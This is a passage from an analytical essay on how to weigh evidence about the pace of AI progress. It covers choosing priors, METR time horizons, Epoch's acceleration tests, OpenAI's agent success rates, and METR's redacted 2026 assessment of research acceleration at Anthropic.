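Averaging also limits how extreme a prior can reasonably be. Someone might give 80% weight to a default that gives a claim a one-in-ten-million chance and 20% weight to a default that gives it a 10% chance. The average is 2%. To get below 0.1%, she would have to give the second default less than 1% weight, which means being almost certain that it is the wrong approach. The count of centuries yields a minuscule prior, but few people should be confident enough in that method for their average to stay that small.

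One mistake is to count the same facts twice. A forecaster who bases the prior on the past trend in time horizons has already used those measurements and can't cite them again as evidence. Only a result above or below the trend, or new information about its causes, should then change the forecast. A sceptic makes the same mistake by choosing a low prior because earlier AI predictions failed, then citing those failures as a reason to go lower.

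### Priors that protect a conclusion

People can choose a prior for the sake of the answer it leads to, often without noticing. Some signs are easy to look for:

- The prior falls whenever the evidence improves. A critic who said 10% last year, and who now says that of course the starting point was always 1%, is adjusting the prior to keep the result the same. Writing it down beforehand, with the date, prevents this.
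- The reference class has become oddly specific. "New technologies" is a class that someone might choose before knowing the answer. "Software products whose makers wanted to raise money" probably isn't, and neither is "exponential trends in computing that continued".
- The forecaster switches defaults between topics. Some sceptics assume no change in level for AI capabilities but a steady growth rate for the economy. Some enthusiasts trust a three-year trend in test scores and dismiss two centuries of steady economic growth as a blip. Karnofsky came close to this when he suggested that the last two hundred years might be one, although he also gave reasons not to put much weight on the projection.
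- No realistic evidence could overcome it. From a prior of 1 in 10 million, evidence with a ratio of 1,000 gets you to 1 in 10,000. Anyone who starts there has in effect decided not to look.

A good way to test a rule for choosing priors is to apply it to a date in the past. A rule that would have given almost no chance to AI writing most of Anthropic's code by mid-2026 sets priors too low, and one that would have made it nearly certain that radiologists would be out of work by 2021 sets them too high. One failure proves little, since unlikely things do happen, but a rule that keeps failing in the same direction needs changing.

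### What is left of the burden of proof

Two forecasters can locate their disagreement without deciding which of them bears the burden of proof. Suppose one gives a claim 60% and the other gives it 15%, so their odds differ by a factor of 8.5. Both can be asked to explain the gap. If they started at 30% and 10%, their starting probabilities account for a factor of about 3.9, and their readings of the evidence account for the remaining factor of about 2.2. They then know that they disagree more about the starting probability and can argue about that.

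The phrase "burden of proof" is still useful in some settings. Courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. This doesn't imply that most defendants are innocent, and a jury can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty. A commenter on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* similarly argued that where a court or legislature has a formal burden of proof, the procedure settles who bears it, but that an informal burden is no substitute for making the best decision with what we know.

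Public debate needs such a rule as well, because anyone can announce that AI will transform the world by next summer, and nobody has time to refute every such claim. We can reasonably expect people who want attention, money or a new law to show their reasoning, and expect more from a company that profits if people believe it. Forecasters who won't do this have no right to public trust, but their forecasts may still be correct. When someone fails to make their case, listeners should return to the probability supported by their own prior and whatever else they know, which might be 3% or 40%. A critic who wants them to go lower must also give reasons.

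## Weighing published measurements of AI progress

After setting a starting probability, a forecaster has to decide how far each new result should move it. That depends on the ratio between how probable the result would be if progress were speeding up and how probable it would be if it were not. Most public evidence about AI comes as a chart with a rising line, which would rise even if progress were steady. When a company announces that its new model is its best yet, the ratio is close to 1, because companies say that about nearly every release.

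A claim that AI progress is speeding up also needs a date for the change. AI may have improved faster since 2024 than before, and it may be improving faster now than in 2025. Much of the evidence for the earlier speedup has no bearing on the later one.

### One measurement against several trends

In January 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It also gave two growth rates. Since 2019 the horizon had doubled every 196 days on average, but since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days. Four months (120 days) after Opus 4.5, these rates predict quite different values:

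320 minutes × 2^(120/196) ≈ 490 minutes, or about 8 hours

320 minutes × 2^(120/89) ≈ 815 minutes, or about 14 hours

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The slow trend's prediction of 8.2 hours falls just below that interval, which counts against the trend but may not refute it.

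But the interval covers only the error in measuring Mythos, and METR's value for Opus 4.5 was uncertain too. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 450 minutes, the slow trend predicts 11.5 hours for Mythos, which is within the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A rough calculation can allow for both errors by assuming that a measurement is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. The interval then implies a typical error of a factor of about 1.6, and if the Opus 4.5 value was equally uncertain, the two errors combine to a factor of about 2. The table also includes the 129-day doubling time given by Globaia, a site that republishes METR's data, and a made-up doubling time of 60 days to represent growth that sped up again in 2026.

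| Doubling time | Predicted horizon after four months | Chance of a reading of 16 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 8 hours | 16% |
| 129 days | 10 hours | 25% |
| 89 days | 14 hours | 40% |
| 60 days | 21 hours | 67% |

The likelihood ratio for 89 days against 196 days is 40/16, or 2.5. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely should now give the faster one a probability of about 71%, and one who gave it 20% should raise that to about 38%. Treating the 320 minutes as exact would have made the chances 37% and 8%, a ratio of nearly 5. The right ratio probably lies between these two, because METR used the same tasks for both models, and some errors in the tasks would shift both measurements the same way and cancel out.

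In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The 320 minutes dates from before the correction and the Mythos figure from after it. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, the growth started from 256 minutes, the predictions fall to 6.5 and 11 hours, and the ratio rises to about 3. So here the correction slightly helps the faster trend, although someone who had heard only that METR lowered its numbers might well have guessed the opposite. (METR had also fitted the 89-day trend to the uncorrected values, so that trend would itself come out a little slower.)

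The bigger problem is that METR has few long tasks, and to measure a model it needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, and METR researcher David Rein warned that calling it "extremely noisy" was meant literally. The longest task in the suite takes a person about 30 hours, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026).

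METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable, so the Mythos result is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. It moderately supports the 89-day doubling trend over the 196-day one. It does little to distinguish the 89-day trend from a doubling time of 60 days, which is the comparison that matters most to anyone who thinks progress sped up again in 2026.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

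A single model can't show whether AI progress has accelerated, but dozens of models compared on several measures might. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and acceleration means that the doublings come faster.

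To build the mathematics index, Epoch had to compare models that had taken different tests. It borrowed a method from educational testing and assumed that

probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability exceeds the difficulty by two units, the chance is 88%. Epoch estimated all these numbers together, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

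It then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A third was a line with at most one bend. The other five steepen over time, ranging from a mild logarithmic curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve nearly always fits the past better than a stiff one, partly by fitting the noise. Epoch therefore judged the curves on data it had held back. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated this until the end of the data. It compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. Epoch also repeated the test with four different ways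 of selecting the models, and checked how easily the best-performing curve changed when it dropped an observation or a block of them.

On three of the four measures, the single straight line predicted badly and the two separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which is not how companies have been training their models. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

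This is fairly strong evidence that AI began improving faster at mathematics and programming around 2024. If nothing had changed, the straight line should have predicted about as well as the other curves. As Epoch says, the evidence is weaker for other kinds of work, because software can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically. That makes these fields ideal for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch also chose its candidate curves knowing that reasoning models had attracted wide attention, and holding back data doesn't correct for that.

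The study provides little evidence on whether progress is still accelerating. Two straight lines describe a pace that changes once and then stays constant, but several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well. The two shapes are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose one index rises by 15 points a year and another rises by 15*t* + 2.5*t*² points in *t* years. They differ by 2.5 points after one year, which a single good release could produce, and by 22.5 after three.

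The ECI results since then appear to follow the straight line. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months later, scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee's note for Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026). That is a gain of about 15 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 in Epoch's version. A slight acceleration could explain the difference of 2.4 points a year, but so could a different choice of tests and dates.

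Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a larger change. METR estimates that the company's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that a one-time jump with Mythos could explain the data from public models alone, but says that unreleased models rule out that explanation.

A single index also does not show differences that matter to particular forecasts. Lee splits the ECI by subject and finds that Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but scores 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The software score is more relevant to forecasts of the automation of programming, and Astra's release did not set a record on it.

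### Does the trend carry over to real work?

METR has always said that its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026) quotes METR's list of differences: software scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. That overstates the problem, because contrived tasks can still show which of two models is better, but it is a fair warning against treating the hours on METR's chart as hours of work in a real job.

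*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks given to them by OpenAI's own researchers. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

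OpenAI published more data in November, in a sequel with the same main title. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the main success rates:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users.

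Naam based his November essay on this data and on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published for a single period. He estimated the agents' 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

He compared these with what benchmarks would predict, using his rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling. A rough reconstruction of his OpenAI comparison starts from the four hours for Mythos, whose ECI is about 160 by outside estimates. Astra's 166 is a little more than one doubling higher, which gives about nine hours, or 33 times 16 minutes. For Google he finds a factor of 41, and for the original *AI 2027* scenario more than 100. He adds that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than in either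 the scenario or the extrapolated METR chart.

Naam himself gives one of the best replies. METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts, this difference could explain much of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about three.

The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters. In October OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. A METR-style curve through each month's two success rates puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These figures are crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures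 are especially crude because they lie well outside the data. But they suggest how Naam and his opponents can both be right about the pace. The agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at many short ones, perhaps because they fail at some kinds of work regardless of length.

The success rate that matters depends on the job. If a researcher can see at a glance whether an experiment has run, an agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of work. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, or failures have serious consequences, even 80% may be too low. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), calls 50% a low bar and notes that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%. He is right on both points, and a forecast of fully automated research needs evidence at success rates closer to those than to METR's 50%.

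Another reply is that a constant gap only delays the forecast gains. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or twenty months if horizons double every four months. Naam accepts this, so his argument depends heavily on his claim that the gap is growing. Some evidence counts against that claim. Todd reports that when METR rated its tasks for messiness, AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. METR has also found that AI improves in other domains at rates generally similar to its original seven-month doubling time. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, so this evidence doesn't fully answer Naam.

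The most awkward problem for both sides is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy jobs and 30% of hard ones. If four-fifths of its jobs are easy, its success rate is 78%. If its users become more ambitious and only two-fifths are easy, the rate drops to 54%, though the agent is the same. The rate can also rise without the agent improving, if people learn which jobs it does well and stop giving it the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of its improvement. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would remove the problem, but no company has published such a set.

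Naam is right that an extrapolated horizon of nine hours doesn't mean AI can be trusted with a working day of research. His evidence about the pace of progress is thinner, since it covers a few months at one company. A slow rise in the 80% horizon is somewhat more likely if automated research is many years away than if it is due in 2027, but twice as likely seems more reasonable than ten times. Someone who gave the 2027 date a 50% chance would then lower it to 33%.

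### Counting the same evidence several times

*The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (Hanania, 2026) quotes a critic, writing as Mouthy Infidel, who argues that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth, and that extrapolating them suggests very short timelines. Two of these measures share tasks. RE-Bench is a set of research problems on which an expert can make progress in eight hours, and *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) explains that it is one of the three collections of tasks from which METR built its original measure. Treating the three results as separate evidence therefore counts some of the same tasks twice.

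Scores on tests with no tasks in common can still move together, because companies train models on programming and mathematics in general. Suppose scores on a programming test jump, and this is three times as likely if AI as a whole is accelerating as if it is not. Scores on two more programming tests then jump. Given the first jump, each of these was perhaps 95% likely if AI as a whole was accelerating and 85% likely if only programming was. Each therefore multiplies the odds of general acceleration by only about 1.1, and all three jumps together multiply them by about 3.7. A forecaster who started with a 20% probability of general acceleration should end at 48%. If she had treated the jumps as independent and multiplied the odds by 3 for each, she would have reached 87%.

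The same reasoning applies to Epoch's study. Its three measures that showed acceleration all draw on mathematics or programming and cover many of the same models, so they provide less evidence than three independent results would. WeirdML, which did not show acceleration, is more informative than another mathematics test would have been, because its result was harder to predict from the other three.

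It helps to look for measurements with different weaknesses. In November 2026 OpenAI published one that uses no test questions. It measures perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training and before the later stages that teach the model to reason or use tools. By this measure OpenAI's models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but have improved a great deal since. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes that as further support for acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little unseen text. Still, a mistake in this measurement would probably have a different cause from a mistake in METR's suite.

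### Reading a trend near the top of a test

Suppose four successive models fail 40, 20, 10 and 5 questions out of 100. Their scores are 60, 80, 90 and 95, so the gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5. On a plot of the scores, progress appears to slow, even though each model made half as many mistakes as the one before. If the answer key is wrong on three questions, a perfect model scores 97, and the scores stop rising there.

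The time horizon has no maximum score, so a test that has become too easy produces a different error. When a model fails very few tasks, almost any high value fits the results. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours, which would mean no progress since Opus 4.5 three months earlier, to 66 hours, which would mean a twelvefold rise. Epoch's mathematics index would have the same problem with a model that answered every question correctly, because the formula would put no upper limit on the model's ability.

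The usual remedy is a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, and Second Thoughts points out that replacing tests so often makes it impossible to draw a long trend line. METR's staff have not found an easy solution. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) called their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. People who expect fast progress tend to cite the first half of that title, but the measurement difficulty described in the second half makes the first less certain.

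### Treating one new model as a new trend

Suppose an index has risen by 5 points every four months, from 140 to 155, and the next model scores 170. The model after that should score 165 if the 170 was luck or a measurement error, 175 if it was a one-off step and the old rate resumes, and 185 if the index now gains 15 points every four months. The 170 fits all three explanations, and the next model or two will do more to separate them than further study of the existing scores.

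Todd faced this situation in spring 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two. Outside estimates on Epoch's scale put it on trend. (A commenter pointed out that those estimates were simply Anthropic's figures converted to the other scale, which allowed comparison with other companies' models, so they weren't a second measurement.) Todd considered four explanations:

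- Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind on the index.
- Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't keep doing. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
- AI had begun to learn general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would keep speeding up its progress on long tasks.
- AI was helping Anthropic's researchers so much that they could now improve it three times as fast.

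He thought the first two most plausible. Against the last, he cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because research also needs computing power, that would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would, by the company's own estimate, less than double the pace, so both figures imply far less than a threefold speedup.

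Todd also listed what to look for next, including whether METR would estimate Mythos's 80% horizon at around six hours, as Anthropic's index implied. METR's estimate was four hours. That is less than the acceleration story predicted but about four times the one hour he gave for Opus 4.6, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, started from METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, 14.5 hours, and fitted a curve whose doubling time had shrunk to 77 days. He concluded that AI would reach a 60-hour milestone from *AI 2027* in July 2026, eight months earlier than that scenario predicted. METR later corrected its estimate to 12 hours. Starting from 12 hours, a doubling time of 89 days puts the milestone around the start of September 2026, and one of 196 days puts it in May 2027. Nobody could have checked the July forecast, because METR doesn't trust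 its task suite's measurements above 16 hours.

People who expect slow progress make the same mistake. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best model. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model would manage an eightfold rise that year, and was right. But Mythos reached four hours a few months into 2026, which would have greatly surprised anyone who had taken GPT-5's small gain as the new pace.

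### Usage, revenue and controlled trials

People who distrust tests often look at usage instead. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. TechRadar gives $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October. This is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but the timing is harder to interpret. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that the sharp rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the rise partly reflects when OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each, but OpenAI notes that they had more computing power.

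Revenue is Todd's favourite measure because it is hard to fake. He finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth speeds up. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 100 to 370 to 1,810 to 12,430, and its annual growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.9-fold. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so some of the rise in Todd's figures must come from Anthropic's growing share. He proposes watching whether Anthropic keeps up its pace once it has no more customers to take from OpenAI.

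A controlled trial can show cause and effect more clearly. Researchers randomly choose the tasks on which people may use AI, forbid it on the rest, and compare how long the tasks take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that this is becoming difficult because many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is no longer very informative.

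| Evidence | What it can distinguish | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend | A clear change of pace on problems that software can mark, given a year or more of models | A constant faster pace from one that is still rising; general progress from progress in mathematics and programming |
| Time horizon | Doubling times that differ by a factor of two, given several models | An 89-day doubling time from a 60-day one when models exceed 16 hours; hours on a test from hours of real work |
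| Controlled trial | Help that AI causes from help that people only believe they get | Faster individual tasks from faster research as a whole |
| Usage data | Jobs that agents can do from jobs that they can't, at one company | Better models from new access, bigger budgets or a different choice of tasks |
| Revenue | Products that customers will pay for from impressive demonstrations | Better models from price changes, or faster growth from a shift in market share |

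## Weighing company statements and evidence the public cannot see

The best AI models are usually ones that nobody outside the company that made them can use. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it still had not released in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Published benchmarks lag behind such models and leave out much of what a forecaster would like to know, such as how quickly researchers can run experiments and how far they would get without AI.

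Outsiders have tried to measure AI's effect on technical work themselves, with mixed success. In a METR trial from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR started a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its data. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably gain less from AI than those who refused, so the trial probably understates how much AI helps.

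Forecasters therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them, and on the few outsiders whom companies let in.

### How motives change the value of a statement

Suppose we want to know whether a company's research has doubled in speed. The company can announce that it has, deny it, or say nothing. Each cell in this table gives the chance of one response if the doubling were real, the chance if it were not, and the likelihood ratio. The chances are invented.

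| Company's main motive | Announces a doubling | Denies a doubling | Keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that matters here | 70%, 5%: ratio 14 | 5%, 70%: ratio 0.07 | 25%, 25%: ratio 1 |
| To exaggerate | 90%, 45%: ratio 2 | 1%, 25%: ratio 0.04 | 9%, 30%: ratio 0.3 |
| To play down | 20%, 1%: ratio 20 | 50%, 80%: ratio 0.6 | 30%, 19%: ratio 1.6 |
| To keep secrets | 14%, 1%: ratio 14 | 1%, 14%: ratio 0.07 | 85%, 85%: ratio 1 |

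A company that likes to exaggerate would often announce a doubling that hadn't happened, so its announcement is weak evidence, but its denial is stronger evidence than anyone else's. The reverse is true of a company that prefers to understate its progress. Secrecy by itself makes statements rarer but not less reliable. But a company that publishes its flattering numbers and calls the others confidential is exaggerating, even if every number is correct.

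Real companies have all these motives at once. Tom's Hardware observes that Anthropic's figures from June 2026 were self-reported, unaudited, and published days after the company had filed to go public. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. That may well be right, but if the rate had barely moved, Anthropic could have left it out without readers noticing.

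Vague wording also lowers the ratio. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic meant when it seemed to endorse a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood considers that very unlikely. A looser meaning, such as that staff write some kinds of code four times as fast, is much easier to believe but supports a much smaller change in a forecast.

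By August, Anthropic also had a reason to report modest gains. It has set an early warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates research, and a company that admits crossing such a threshold has to explain how it will respond. In its public Risk Report that month, Anthropic said AI had significantly increased research speed, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were getting too easy for the models.

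METR later read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

So the public sentence was accurate but not very informative, because it would also have been accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low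 risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provided the evidence that most influenced forecasters in late 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

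They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount, AI use and algorithmic improvements. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts of a future model's performance. According to the passages Zvi quotes, they met frequently with the two people they believe know most about measuring this acceleration at Anthropic.

Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and, partway through the review, dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records for their scores. An error in Anthropic's testing could therefore have affected METR's analysis.

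METR has interests of its own. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

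METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising, in a passage available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It reasons that research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends on ever more computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. This view makes it less likely that METR found an acceleration simply because it was looking for one.

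### Where the factor of two comes from

For its main public measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on the company's own index, the AECI, before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
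| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer, unreleased models. If 1.9 is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

The 95% interval is too narrow to measure the whole uncertainty. It accounts for error in each model's score, but not for uncertainty about which models belong in the comparison or how hard the test questions are. An index of this kind requires an assumption about difficulty. The harder the questions that only the newest models can answer are assumed to be, the greater those models' improvement over their predecessors appears. When METR varied this assumption, its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the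 data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which could make the 1.4 misleading. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic optimises heavily for its own internal tests. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's, which would make it rise faster whenever those skills improved faster than others.

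The 1.9 figure also depends on the choice of baseline, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace for that period was 25% faster than the measured one, the figure falls to about 1.5. There are also reasons the true figure might be higher, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

All the estimates in the table are above 1, so the benchmark data support the claim that Anthropic has sped up. They give much less support to a doubling. For that conclusion, METR also relied on the interviews, the surveys and internal evidence that it could not publish.

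### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at twice the old rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without that help, progress would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The quantity in Anthropic's August report is slightly different because the report compared research with AI to research without any, while METR's baseline is a period when AI already helped a little.

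METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of it is due to AI. The 80% is therefore an informed guess and is better treated as a range.

The staff's estimates of their own productivity are far higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, the office chat program, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

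The polls and METR's estimate could still both be right. Suppose a research project spends half its time on work that AI makes 12 times as fast and half waiting for training runs to finish. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of its old time, so it is only 1.85 times as fast overall.

Anthropic claims that its staff merged eight times as much code as before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this claim to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. He notes that others at METR disagree, and Anthropic has never claimed that the extra lines are equally valuable.

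### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on the redacted material. It lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks.

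Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that a precise account of what is driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right trade-off, though it is still considering the question. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

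This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods. It is less convincing as a reason to hide every summary number, because a competitor learns little from hearing that algorithms improved by some percentage if nobody explains how. Readers also have reason to be suspicious of the timing, because Anthropic planned to go public later that month, in what might be the largest share offering ever, and had an obvious interest in controlling what investors read. McCandlish's reason may still be the real one, and the redactions would probably look much the same under either motive.

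METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Because readers can't examine the evidence themselves, they have to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal on a question this important.

Markus Brinsa, who writes for the firm Seikouri, objects more sharply that the public received a verdict without the evidence for it. He also complains about the months of delay between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. If each model helps to build the next, outside oversight may matter most during those months. Bot Mutiny adds that METR published no figures for the separate stages of model training and no forecasts for future models, so readers can't tell where the speedup happens or whether METR expects it to last.

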